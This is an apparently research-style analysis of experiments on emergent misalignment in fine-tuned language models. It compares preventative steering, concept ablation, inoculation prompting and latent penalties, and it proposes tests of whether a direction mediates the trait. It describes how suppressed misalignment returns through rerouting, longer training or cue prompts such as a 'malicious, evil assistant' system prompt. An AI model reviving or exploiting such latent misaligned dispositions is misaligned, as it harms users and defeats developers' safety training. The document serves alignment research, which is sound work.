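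Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come close to providing a real version of the table. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell.

They then tried to produce exceptions to that relationship by changing the learning rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that decayed smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. Among pairs of runs where one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, they looked for the largest difference in alignment score.

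With 24 test questions, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With at least 200 questions, it was 1.5 to 4.1 points, so the small question set had produced much of the apparent advantage. Changing the pace of training seems to move a model along roughly the same curve of score against loss. If an ablated model scored 30 points better than an ordinary one at the same loss, a change of pace would not explain the gap well.

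Across the learning-rate experiments, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics, but only 0.51 on 200 general user questions. These experiments covered one model and one dataset. Researchers would need to plot the curve relating loss to alignment score for their own setup before judging whether an ablated run lies off it.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this, because they found almost no correlation between task progress and alignment (mean 0.07). But they measured task progress by the security of the model's code, which had often stopped changing by the time misalignment appeared and so couldn't predict it.

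Medical-advice experiments in two papers give moderate evidence against the slower-learning explanation. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, the steered model gave 57% as many misaligned answers to medical questions as the unsteered one, but only about 1% as many to general questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, broad misalignment had usually appeared before the loss was halfway to its final value. If steering had only slowed learning, a model that kept more than half of the narrow behaviour should therefore have shown some broad misalignment too. The evidence is only moderate because the two papers used different models and measured fit differently.

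Researchers could apply the same test to Chen and Arditi's experiment on new facts, where the steered model learned somewhat fewer facts than the ordinary one. A checkpoint from the ordinary run with the same accuracy as the steered model, 79%, would show how much hallucination normally comes with learning that many facts. If hallucination at that checkpoint were near its level before training, steering might have had little more effect than stopping training early.

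### Training on fewer examples

Casademunt and colleagues address this objection in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, concluding that their method does not work by limiting how much the model learns overall. They compared the ablated models with models trained on fewer insecure-code examples. At the same code vulnerability score, the ablated models were much less misaligned.

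This comparison holds training fit equal and varies the amount of data instead of the number of steps. If ablation had only reduced how much the model learned, an ablated model should have been about as misaligned as a model with the same vulnerability score that had seen fewer examples. It was much less misaligned. For concept ablation, this is the most direct published evidence against both slower-learning explanations.

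Matching the models on vulnerability score may not match them on training progress. If the score had nearly levelled off, two models could share it even though one had trained several times as far as the other. The post describes the difference between the models only as "much less misaligned", so it is hard to judge whether a gap in training progress could account for it. Matching the models on training loss as well would strengthen the comparison.

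Training on fewer examples is also a different intervention from taking smaller steps. A set of 1,000 examples has less variety than one of 6,000, which might change how broadly the model generalizes. If the model trains on the smaller set several times, it may also memorize particular answers. Training on the full dataset at a lower learning rate would test the slower-learning explanation more directly.

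The fewer-examples comparison is also consistent with some explanations other than mediation. A model that had lost the ability to play a malicious character could still write insecure code, so it would also be less misaligned at a given vulnerability score. The same is true of a model under a constraint that happened to block broad changes more than narrow ones. The comparison shows that ablation changes what the model learns relative to how well it learns the task, but it doesn't show why.

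### What longer training can reveal

An intervention could also slow only the broad trait. Suppose, in the two-speed example, that ablation leaves the narrow rate at 0.5 but cuts the broad rate from 0.02 to 0.0015. When the narrow fit reaches 0.999, the broad trait is at 0.02, so the run passes the equal-fit test. But the ablation has only delayed the trait, which would reach 0.78 after 1,000 steps.

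This would happen if the model could learn the trait fastest through the ablated direction but could also learn it more slowly through others. Researchers can detect this only by training for longer.

In Nadaf's experiment, the ablated model's misalignment stayed near zero for eight times as long as ordinary training had taken to reach 30%. If the ablated model was learning the same way but more slowly, it must have been learning at less than an eighth of the normal speed.

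His measurements on insecure code also suggest that a moderate slowdown would not be enough. By step 20 of 375, the log-probability margin for misaligned answers had moved about 95% of the way to its final value. At a tenth of the normal learning rate, 375 steps would take the model as far as 37 ordinary steps, by which point the margin would have almost finished moving.

Most of that movement has little to do with misalignment, because the margin rose nearly as much in a control run on the same code presented as educational. But the difference between the two runs also appeared early. It was 2.9 nats (units of natural log-probability) at step 20, 4.6 at step 50 and 4.5 at the end. This measurement differs in kind from Schreiber and Goldstein's, because the margin can shift towards misaligned answers well before the model often produces them.

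Weaker training fit is harder to rule out in Nadaf's experiment. The ablated model's adherence to the narrow task fell to zero, so the only ordinary checkpoint that matches it may come from the very start of training. A model that had learned almost nothing from the financial advice would give the same result after one pass or two. Measuring the finished model's loss on the training examples would help. If it were close to the original model's loss, the ablation would have prevented nearly all learning, and the absence of misalignment would need no further explanation.

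Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the opposite pattern with BLOCK-EM. The final training loss rose only modestly as they strengthened the penalty, so the models still fitted the financial data well. But misalignment returned with additional training passes, as it would if the penalty had only delayed it.

The follow-up tests favour rerouting over a simple delay. A search of the model whose misalignment had returned found new latents that could control misalignment at the same layer. When the long run was repeated with a penalty on both the old and the new latents, misalignment stayed consistently lower. If the original latents had only been changing more slowly, penalizing others should have made less difference. The larger penalty might also have slowed training further, so a comparison at equal loss would be useful too.

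### Measuring fit with the edit on and off

A comparison at equal fit can mislead if researchers measure fit on the wrong version of the model. The training loss they normally record comes from the model with the edit on, but the held-out tests use the finished model with the edit off.

A model trained with an intervention can fit the data quite differently once the intervention is removed. When the projection is turned off, later layers receive inputs they never trained on, so a model trained with ablation may predict the training answers less well than its recorded loss suggests. In preventative steering, the added vector may itself make the harmful answers more likely, so the recorded loss can match an ordinary run's even though the weights have learned less.

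Researchers should therefore match the finished models on their loss without the edit, and also report their loss with it. If the steered model fits the data as well as an ordinary one only when the vector is present, the vector accounted for part of the fit.

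## The explanation that the intervention changes what is left to learn

Adding a trait's direction during fine-tuning can leave the finished model without the trait, and so can removing the direction. If the model simply acquired the trait through that direction, adding more of it should have made the trait stronger.

The rationale for preventative steering explains half of this puzzle. An optimizer changes the weights only where the change reduces the loss. If an added vector already makes the harmful answers likely, changing the weights to produce them would reduce the loss little. When the developer removes the vector, the weights have never learned the trait.

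The other half of the puzzle is why ablation works too. Part of the answer is that ablation can also supply the trait.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers every question either harmfully or carefully. Let w be the log-odds of a harmful answer that come from its weights, and c the log-odds that the added vector contributes. During training, the probability of a harmful answer is

σ(w + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

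The loss is lowest when this probability matches the share of harmful answers in the data. If that share is 90%, training ends with w + c = 2.2, regardless of how much comes from w and how much from c. The finished model runs without the vector, so its rate of harmful answers is σ(w). The original model has w = −3, which gives a rate of about 5%.

| Vector's contribution c | Final w | Harmful answers from the finished model |
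|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 5.2 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 8 | −5.8 | 0.3% |
| −2 (steering away) | 4.2 | 99% |

At c = 5.2, the loss is at its minimum before the first step, so the weights don't change. A larger vector overshoots, so training moves the weights the other way to compensate, and the finished model is less harmful than the original.

This may be why sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero when Chen and Arditi steered a model while training it on its own answers. In the example, training at c = 2 on data with the original 5% rate would end with w = −5 and a finished rate of 0.7%, without the model losing any capacity.

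The prediction in the last row is more surprising. Steering away from the trait leaves more to learn, so the finished model should be worse than it would be after ordinary training.

The example does not specify how the weights raise w. They might increase the component along the added vector or use entirely different directions. The suppression depends only on how the vector changes the model's answers during training.

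### The derivation of explaining away

Bhalla and colleagues derive a more general version for training that maximizes a reward while penalizing divergence from the original model. Let π₀(y|x) be the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best model under that objective is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

They treat the reward as a sum of parts, one for each concept that distinguishes the preferred answers. One part may belong to a concept nobody meant to reward, such as sycophancy. Explaining that concept away means accounting for its part of the reward by some other means, so that the weights do not have to change during training to encode the concept.

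Suppose that the developer adds an instruction s asking for the unwanted concept. The instruction changes the log-probability of each answer by

A(x, y) = log π₀(y|x, s) − log π₀(y|x)

If q(y|x) is the distribution of answers that training aims for, the change still to be learned is

log q(y|x) − log π₀(y|x, s) = [log q(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] − A(x, y)

For example, if an answer is 80 times as likely in the training distribution as in the original model, and the instruction alone makes it 20 times as likely, training only has to change the weights enough to make it another 4 times as likely. When a steering vector replaces the instruction, Bhalla and colleagues multiply A by an adjustable coefficient and subtract it from the reward.

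The derivation describes the best model that training could reach but not how training gets there, so it does not identify a mediator. It also assumes that the concepts are independent, which is often false. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as emoji and tables usually declined too, so a vector can explain away more than the trait it is named after.

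In a controlled test, Llama-3.1-8B learned five traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, from training data that had been altered for 5% of prompts. Steering and inoculation prompting both substantially reduced the traits. The methods were less reliable on a standard preference dataset that had weakened the model's refusals, where inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

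After training with steering intended to strengthen refusals, the refusal direction had less influence on the model. The reduction was smaller, but still present, when the researchers extracted the direction again. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention. If so, training had changed how the model responded to the direction, which is different from leaving a trait unlearned. Steering worked better on the rejected answers, where the data discouraged refusal.

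### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour, or an innocent reason for it, to each training prompt, then leaves that text out when using the finished model.

Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Across three training seeds, 4.75%, 5.1% and 5.5% of answers were misaligned without this framing, and none were with it. The model's movement along the misalignment direction also fell close to zero.

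In the finished model, the share of coherent code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%, while the share of coding answers that were coherent rose from 65% to 87%. Explaining away predicts some loss of the narrow behaviour, because the framing accounts for both the insecure code and any malicious character behind it.

Nadaf checked whether inoculation only weakens learning. He measured how far the first optimizer step would move the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. An inoculating prompt reduced that movement, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The reduction also appeared in a measure that ignores the size of the gradient, so the prompt had changed the direction of the step. He didn't train these models to the end, so it is unclear how much of the difference would have lasted.

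These prompts can suppress the same trait as preventative steering without singling out any direction in the activations, though the trait may return when later prompts resemble the training context. So if supplying a trait during training suppresses it afterward, that is weak evidence about any particular direction.

### Whether the direction makes the data easier to fit

Steering can leave the model less to learn from the data only if the added direction makes the training answers more likely. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how the training loss changed as they moved the instruction-tuned model's activations along their misalignment direction. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, compared with about zero when they used a random direction.

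The negative slope on insecure code supports this explanation. But most of the slope also appeared on secure code, so the direction seems to help the model fit code in general. The difference between the two slopes, 0.15, is a better estimate of the effect specific to insecure code, but it comes from a single model.

After full fine-tuning on each of four harmful datasets, the size of the slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for advice on extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates followed the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. This is suggestive, but four datasets would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in 24.

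### Why zero is not a neutral value

A commenter on *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* objected that setting a component to zero is arbitrary, because the residual stream has no preferred origin. One could add a constant vector to every activation and adjust the later layers to subtract it. The network would compute the same function, but zero would correspond to a different behaviour.

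Let m be the average of u·h over the training data. Ablation can then be split into two changes:

h − u(u·h) = h − mu − u(u·h − m)

The term −mu is a constant shift, as in steering. The last term removes the variation around the average. If m is negative and larger values of u·h go with more misalignment, the constant shift pushes the model towards misalignment. Training-time ablation would then be a form of preventative steering.

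The commenter proposed two ways to find out. Researchers could check whether ablation makes latents associated with misalignment more or less active. They could also, without any training, ablate the direction in the original model and see whether its answers become more misaligned.

Nadaf's results show why the sign matters. He tested whether the original model used the subspace by measuring the absolute size of the projection, which does not reveal whether zero lies on the reckless side of the model's usual value. If it does, ablating the subspace would have made the reckless financial advice more likely from the start, leaving less of it to learn. That would account for the loss of both the broad misalignment and the narrow task. Ablating the subspace in an already misaligned model reduced misalignment, so zero corresponds to less misalignment than the value after harmful training, but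 it could still correspond to more than the original value.

### Separating activations from gradients

Casademunt replied that any constant would serve the method's purpose of stopping the subspace from influencing what the model learns. But she agreed that the choice of constant could matter in the way the commenter described. She then described two variants that separate ablation's effect on the activations from its effect on the gradient.

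The variants use a stop-gradient operation, written sg[·], which leaves a value unchanged but lets no gradient through. As before, g is the gradient at the edited activation.

| Variant | Activation passed forward | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | h − u(u·h) | g − u(u·g) |
| Activation-only | h − sg[u(u·h)] | g |
| Gradient-only | h − u(u·h) + sg[u(u·h)], which equals h | g − u(u·g) |

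Casademunt tried both variants on the two models from the original experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. She did not say in her replies which model gave which result, so the models are labelled A and B here.

In model A, activation-only ablation worked almost as well as the full method, but gradient-only ablation did not work. In model B, activation-only ablation left about as much misalignment as ordinary fine-tuning, while gradient-only ablation achieved most of the full method's effect.

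The commenter predicted that ablation was pushing model A towards misalignment, and model B away from it or in some unrelated direction. Casademunt tested this by steering each model during training with a multiple of the average projection. The vector that worked had the same sign as the shift produced by ablation in model A, and the opposite sign in model B. Both results fit the prediction, but she did not directly check how either shift affected the models' answers.

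The constant shift probably doesn't explain the whole effect, even in model A. Casademunt had to multiply the average projection by roughly three to five to recover nearly the full effect, whereas activation-only ablation came close without scaling. Removing the variation between tokens may also have helped.

Activation-only ablation may have failed in model B because earlier layers still receive a gradient along u, even though the projection removes whatever they write along u before later layers can use it. If a larger component along u would reduce the loss, each training step increases that component, but the projection keeps the increase from affecting the loss. The accumulated component would then appear when the developer removes the projection. Full ablation prevents this by blocking the gradient as well.

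Ablation can also change what a model learns in a way that no constant vector can. In another experiment by Casademunt and colleagues, a model had to complete sentences with the grammatically correct pronoun, which in every training example also matched the stereotype for a profession. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to follow the stereotype. Ablating the gender and profession directions improved accuracy on sentences where the correct pronoun went against the stereotype, and across this and similar tasks accuracy sometimes rose from near 0% to near 100%. A constant vector would favour the same pronoun in every sentence, so it could not have accounted for training data in which the answer varied. Ablation more plausibly worked here by removing the information that the shortcut required.

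### Steering away from the trait

Drake and Eberstadt tested the worked example's most distinctive prediction. They fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment direction from the activations, then tested the finished models without the subtraction. The table gives misalignment rates over three training seeds.

| Model | Ordinary training | Steered away from misalignment | Steered along a random direction |
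|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |

Misalignment rose in every seed at both sizes. Lost capacity, regularization and slower learning do not easily explain this rise, since each should reduce misalignment or leave it unchanged. The rise could be explained if the subtracted vector made the harmful answers less likely, because the weights would then have had more to learn.

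The random direction reduced misalignment, by more than a third in the 32B model. A large perturbation along any direction may therefore suppress some misalignment. Researchers who run a preventative steering experiment without a random control could mistake this for an effect of the trait's direction.

The effect of steering strength was less regular than the worked example suggests. In the 7B seed tested at two strengths, misalignment rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% and then 51.2%. In the corresponding 32B results, it rose from 22.1% to 33.5% and then fell to 31.3%.

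Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the direction mediates the misalignment from medical advice, and suggest that the optimizer compensated by moving further along it. The rise shows that training responded to the direction's effect on the answers. But the weights could have produced the same rates by compensating through other directions, so the behavioural result does not show where the compensation took place.

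They also warn that removing a direction may backfire on openly harmful data, though it worked on insecure code, where the harm is hidden. But they ablated the direction for insecure code and subtracted it for medical advice, so the comparison mixes two operations. Nadaf's training-time ablation, by contrast, succeeded on openly reckless financial advice.

When researchers subtract a fixed vector during training, earlier layers can learn to cancel it by writing more of u, and the excess remains in the finished model. Ablation prevents this by deleting whatever those layers write along u. The reversal is therefore a stronger warning against subtracting a direction than against ablating one. However, Nadaf used LoRA on a 14B model, so the training method could also explain some of the difference.

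### Projecting the weight gradient

Gradient-only ablation worked in Casademunt's model B, but Nadaf found that projecting his subspace out of the weight gradient had almost no effect on misalignment. The two operations block different things, although they sound alike.

Nadaf applied LoRA only to matrices that write to the residual stream. It changes each one by a product BA, and he filtered the gradient of B:

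∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

The columns of U span up to 12 directions, taken from the three layers where he had ablated activations. The model learned the narrow task about as well as the unfiltered control, with adherence of 0.819 compared with 0.801 for the control.

The two operations agree for a matrix W that writes directly into the edited activation. If x is the input to W and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, then the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ. Projecting u out of g gives (I − uuᵀ)gxᵀ, which is the same as projecting u out of the weight gradient.

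Gradient-only ablation and Nadaf's filter differ in how they affect weights further upstream. An earlier layer can raise u·h without writing along u itself, by changing the input to a later layer whose existing weights already write along u. Gradient-only ablation removes the signal that would encourage this at the edited point. Nadaf's filter leaves that signal in place and restricts only what the trained matrices write directly. Misalignment could therefore still spread through changes in u·h even if every update satisfied the filter's constraint.

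Adam may also reintroduce a little of the component removed from the gradient, because it rescales each entry separately. Nadaf logged the updates so that this would be visible if it happened.

His null result shows that blocking direct writes to the subspace was not enough. It leaves open whether blocking the gradient through the activations would have worked, because his successful ablation changed the activations and the gradient together.

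### A rival to mediation or a version of it

This account is an alternative to mediation as an explanation of why preventative steering works. Casademunt points out that several vectors may cause similar misalignment, and that steering with any of them, even one that ordinary fine-tuning would never have used, could remove the need to learn it. Success therefore shows that the added vector can substitute for the trait during training, which is closer to the sufficiency claim that injection experiments test than to a claim of mediation.

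The account and the mediation claim can also both be true. If ordinary training would have produced the trait by raising the component along u, an added vector can supply the same rise. The direction then mediates the effect of ordinary training, and explaining away is how steering prevents that effect. But the finished model's answers would look the same if ordinary training had used another direction.

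For ablation, the answer depends on which of its effects was responsible. Gradient-only ablation doesn't change the activations, so it supplies nothing that the model would otherwise have to learn. It should help only if training would have used the signal it blocks, or if blocking any comparable signal would also help. Its success in model B is therefore fairly good evidence that the subspace mattered to how misalignment was learned, though a random-direction version would strengthen that evidence.

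In model A, blocking the gradient did not prevent misalignment, but steering in the same direction as the ablation's shift did. Explaining away fits these results much better than mediation does. Casademunt suggests that, despite the blocked gradient, later layers could have learned to rely more on the existing component, or training could have used other misaligned directions. Neither would count as mediation in the sense used here, because neither requires the data to change the component along u.

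Full ablation greatly reduced misalignment in both models. A researcher who saw only that result would have drawn the same conclusion about the subspace in each model, though the conclusion had good support in model B and very little in model A.

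## Observations that would separate the explanations

Every explanation on the list can account for a clean held-out result, but they predict different results on other tests. The table lists seven of these tests and the results to expect if each explanation alone produced the drop in misalignment. A lower effective learning rate and weaker training fit share a column because most of the tests give the same result for both.

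| Test | Mediation | Lost capacity | Regularization | Slower learning or weaker fit | Less left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a usage-matched random direction during training | Misalignment stays high | Stays high | Falls about as far as with the target | Falls if training slows as much | Stays high |
| Lower the learning rate, or add a KL penalty, and compare at equal training fit | Both controls are more misaligned than the target run | Same as mediation | The KL run is as clean as the target run | The low-rate run is as clean as the target run | Same as mediation |
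| Train on harmless data under the same ablation | The model learns it normally | Learns it badly if the loss is general | Learns it less well | Learns it more slowly | Learns it normally, but existing traits may shift |
| Ask the ablated model to play a villain | Plays it well | Plays it badly | Plays it well | Plays it well | Plays it well |
| Vary the dose | Misalignment follows how much of the harmful shift the edit blocks | Misalignment and role-play fall together | Misalignment follows the total activation removed, in any direction | Misalignment follows training fit | Misalignment can fall below its original rate, and rises if a steering vector changes sign |
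| Ablate in only part of training | Misalignment appears after the edit stops, if there is still loss to reduce | Stays low, or returns slowly | Appears after the edit stops | Resumes along the ordinary curve | Loss jumps when the edit stops, then misalignment appears |
| In the ordinary fine-tuned model, reset the direction to its original value | Misalignment falls | May fall | Little change | Little change | No clear prediction |

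No single test separates mediation from every rival explanation. Mediation and lost capacity predict the same results for the random-direction control and the equal-fit comparison, so those tests cannot favour one over the other. A role-play test can separate these two, but it cannot rule out that the model learned slowly or stayed near its starting point, because such a model can also play a villain. Mediation is hardest to distinguish from the explanation that the edit left less to learn. The best signs of that explanation are a jump in loss when the edit stops and a rise in misalignment when a steering vector changes sign.

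The tests that change training help show whether the model needed the direction to learn the trait. Resetting the direction in the ordinary fine-tuned model leaves the weights fixed, so it helps show whether that model uses the direction to express the trait. A direction could pass every training test and still play only a small part in the ordinary model's misaligned answers. Role-play shows only whether the ablated model can still express a bad character.

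### Controls during training

A usage-matched random direction, one that holds as much of the activation as the target, is a proper test of regularization only if the run that ablates it fits the training data about as well as the run that ablates the target. Suppose ablating the random direction leaves misalignment at 27% and the narrow task intact, while ablating the target removes both. The runs differ in training fit as well as direction, so weaker fit could still explain the result. Nadaf's experiment has this problem, which a usage-matched control alone would not solve.

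The low-rate and KL controls can separate the explanations. Researchers save checkpoints of the low-rate run, train several KL runs with different penalty strengths, and pick the models whose training loss, measured without any edit, equals that of the ablated model. If only the untrained model matches, this comparison is impossible, and the experiment needs a dataset whose narrow task the ablated model can still perform, as with insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's work.

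Training on harmless data with the ablation shows what the ablation does when there is no unwanted trait to block. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs 12 of its 13 harmful datasets with a harmless one that has the same prompts but aligned answers, and uses the same settings and seed for both. Training on both datasets in a pair, with and without the ablation, would give four models to compare.

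The misalignment rate cannot distinguish the two models trained on harmless data, because it will be near zero for both. Researchers should compare them on a task with its own score, such as learning the new facts that Chen and Arditi taught. They should also measure traits that the data does not teach, such as sycophancy. If ablation changes those traits in training on harmless data, it is doing more than preventing the model from learning harmful behaviour.

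### Varying the dose

Ablation has no natural strength setting. Researchers could remove only a fraction a of the component:

h ← h − a u(u·h)

Training can easily compensate for a partial ablation. At a = 0.5, later layers receive half of what earlier layers write along u, so earlier layers can restore the full value by writing twice as much. When the edit is removed after training, the model then has twice the usual component along u. At a = 0.9, full compensation would leave it with ten times the usual component. Misalignment could therefore rise at intermediate values of a and then fall at a = 1, even if the direction mediated the whole effect. A short training run might not compensate fully, which makes it even harder to predict how misalignment will vary with a.

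It is better to vary how many directions the edit covers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this by penalizing between 1 and 20 latents. Misalignment fell as the set grew, with a pronounced drop at about 13. When they penalized only the three latents added between 10 and 13, the effect was weak. The drop seems to have come from covering enough latents together, not from adding a few especially important ones.

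This pattern fits mediation by a subspace, but it also fits regularization, because a larger set constrains the model more. Researchers could separate the two by plotting the same curve for latents that are equally active but failed the steering tests. If both curves fell similarly, the amount of constraint would explain the drop.

### Ablating in only part of training

Ablating the direction throughout training cannot show when it mattered. Researchers could instead stop the ablation partway through, or start it late.

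The best time to ablate depends on when the trait forms. In Nadaf's ordinary runs, misalignment had already reached 30% after a quarter of one pass through the data. Because the trait would already have formed, ablating only in the second half would test whether training maintains it through the direction. Ablating only in the first quarter would test whether the trait needs the direction to form.

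Suppose the projection is applied only during the first quarter of training, and misalignment then rises to 27% by the end of the second. The projection would have suppressed misalignment without doing lasting damage, which is evidence against lost capacity. The rise would be only weak evidence for mediation, because misalignment also returned when Soligo and colleagues removed their KL penalty.

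If misalignment stays low after the projection ends, the model may have lost the capacity to become misaligned, or it may have fitted the data so well under the projection that almost no loss remained to drive further change. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by switching to a fresh set of harmful examples when the projection ends. A large jump in training loss at the switch would mean that the fit had depended on the projection.

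### Replacing the direction prompt by prompt

The most direct test of expression leaves the ablated model aside. It takes the ordinary misaligned model and gives the direction the value it has in the original model on the same text. If h is the misaligned model's activation at some token and h₀ is the original model's, the edit is

h ← h + u(u·h₀ − u·h)

Suppose u·h₀ is 1.2 on a medical question and −0.5 on a history question, and fine-tuning raises both by 0.8, to 2.0 and 0.3. Replacement undoes only that change, returning the values to 1.2 and −0.5. Ablation would set both to zero, which would remove information the original model used on the first question and leave the second above its original value.

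While the misaligned model writes its answer, the original model reads the same text one token behind and supplies the replacement value for each new token. The drop in the misalignment rate with the replacement estimates the indirect effect in the finished model, apart from one mismatch. The indirect effect compares harmful training with benign training, so a model trained on the matched harmless data is a better source for h₀ than the original model. Running the test with both sources would show whether the difference matters.

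Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Replace a usage-matched random direction in the same way. If misalignment falls as much, the target is not special.
- Copy the misaligned model's values into the original model. This measures Pearl's version of the indirect effect, at doses that training really produced.
- Make the replacement at one layer and then at every layer, because later layers can write the component back.

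Replacement would help interpret Nadaf's generation-time result, where zeroing the subspace removed about 10 of 28 percentage points. If replacement removed 20 points, zero was a poor choice of value. If it also removed 10 points, other directions probably mediate most of the expression.

Researchers can apply the same edit during training. While the model learns from harmful data, its component along u is held at the value a frozen copy of the original model produces at each token. This clamped run blocks the change along u without erasing ordinary information or shifting the activation towards the trait. It comes closer than zero-ablation to the comparison needed to test the claim about learning, but it requires an extra forward pass for each batch.

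### Why restoring the direction is weak evidence

If adding the direction back to the model trained under ablation made misalignment return, that would not by itself show that the ablation had removed exactly what the model needed to become misaligned.

Mediation, regularization and slow learning all predict that misalignment will return when u, the ablated direction, is added to the ablated model. Nadaf showed that adding u also produces misalignment in a model that was never trained on harmful data, so the ablated model might respond in the same way whether or not it had learned anything from that data. Ablation gives the later layers almost no training in how to use u, so they probably still respond to it much as they did originally.

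The size of the push needed to make each model misaligned is more informative. If the ablated model learned the rest of the trait and lacks only the component, it should need a smaller push than the untouched model. If both need the same push, the ablated model probably learned little of the trait outside that component. If the ablated model stays harmless under a push that makes the untouched model misaligned, it may have lost the capacity for misalignment.

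Nadaf ran a dose comparison of this kind, but on a different model. He projected his persona subspace out of six weight matrices in the untouched model, a change of well under 1% of their total size, and did no training. He then injected the subspace's leading direction and measured the log-probability margin for misaligned answers on 75 prompts. He did not have a judge score any generated answers.

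The edit did not make the margin any harder to raise. The smallest dose tested that raised it by more than 4 nats was 0.15, both with and without the edit. The margin then rose 1.21 times as fast in the edited model (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). A random direction had almost no effect. About 97% of the subspace extracted again from the edited model lay inside the space the edit had cleared.

Nadaf concludes that this edit suppresses the disposition without removing it. That is fair, but the edit had little chance of withstanding the injection. He changed only some of the matrices that write the direction, and the injection supplies the direction without them. He left the layers that read it unchanged. Other layers can still write it, which probably explains why he found it again. The experiment is a good warning against judging a weight edit by the model's ordinary answers. It provides little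 evidence about a model trained under ablation, though Nadaf could apply the same procedure to one.

### How misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM

If the trait returns when researchers keep training with the edit in place, they can look for how it returned. In the most detailed example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on financial advice for two passes with a penalty strength of 3,000, and about 32% of held-out answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 chosen latents had not simply reactivated on the training data.

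Misalignment might have returned for any of three reasons. The latents might have changed their meaning as the model changed, so that the penalty no longer covered the right features. The layers after the penalized layer might have learned to produce misalignment without relying on that layer. Or the earlier layers might have rerouted the trait through other directions at the penalized layer.

They found little evidence that the latents had changed meaning. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well after two passes. This is only a rough check, since overall reconstruction can stay accurate while a few latents change what they do.

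Researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers up to the 20th, where they applied the penalty. Misalignment still returned, so its return did not require changes in the later layers.

They then used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal activations with those of another model on the same text. At each step of generating an answer, they replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had the weights from the harmful training, but they did not produce misalignment when they received the original model's activations. Replacing only the prompt's activations reduced misalignment more at early layers than at late ones, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu call weak but consistent evidence.

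The patch replaced the whole activation, so it shows that the misalignment passed through layer 20 but not which direction carried it. Replacing only the 20 penalized latents, prompt by prompt, would test whether they carried it. If the misalignment had rerouted through other latents, resetting the penalized ones should have little effect, while resetting those other latents should reduce it.

A renewed search for such latents gave some support. Ustaomeroglu and Qu scored each latent by how much misalignment it could induce in the original model plus how much it could remove from the misaligned one. The best 20 new latents were weaker than the original 20, averaging 14 percentage points compared with 24. The larger penalty that kept misalignment lower in longer training covered 100 latents from both searches.

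Together, the tests make rerouting the most likely reason for the return. However, the penalty was near zero on the financial training text, and the original latents could still have become more active on the held-out questions. Measuring them there would take little work. A control with 100 equally active latents that failed the steering tests would also show how much of the later improvement came from the larger constraint.

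Rerouting, in which the model learns the trait through other latents while the original ones are ablated, counts against the claim that the trait can form only through the original latents. Those latents may still have mediated the trait in ordinary training, when the model was free to use them. Rerouting also weakens the inference from a short ablation run, because the trait may be absent after one pass only because the model has not yet learned another route.

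### Cues that bring a suppressed trait back

A suppressed trait can also return without further training, if the prompt supplies the right cue. Most of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on five harmful advice datasets. Every training example began with a prompt telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average when tested with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. Less direct prompts, such as requests for risky advice or unusual tips, also raised the rate.

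Kwon and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a harmless-looking cue, "You write secure code", brought misalignment back in a model inoculated with the malicious prompt. They therefore tested whether a cue works because its wording resembles the training prompt or because it puts the model into a similar internal state. They compared the activation at the last token before the answer with the average over the training examples.

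Similarity in activations predicted the misalignment rate better than similarity in wording did. The rank correlations for activations were 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for wording. For a second trait, answering in capital letters, the correlation was about 0.9 for activations and slightly negative for wording. Kwon and colleagues stress that these results are correlational and do not show that the similarity mediates the return.

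According to Kwon and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues) found that three common fixes can leave misalignment that particular cues trigger. The fixes are inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, and training on harmless examples afterwards.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such cues by inventing a new token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which unsafe behaviour belonged to a context marked by that token, then trained it to give risky advice within that context. Without the token, 17% of its answers on broad tests were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model not trained on those documents. But they call the boundary leaky, because prompts resembling the training prompts still raised misalignment when the token was absent.

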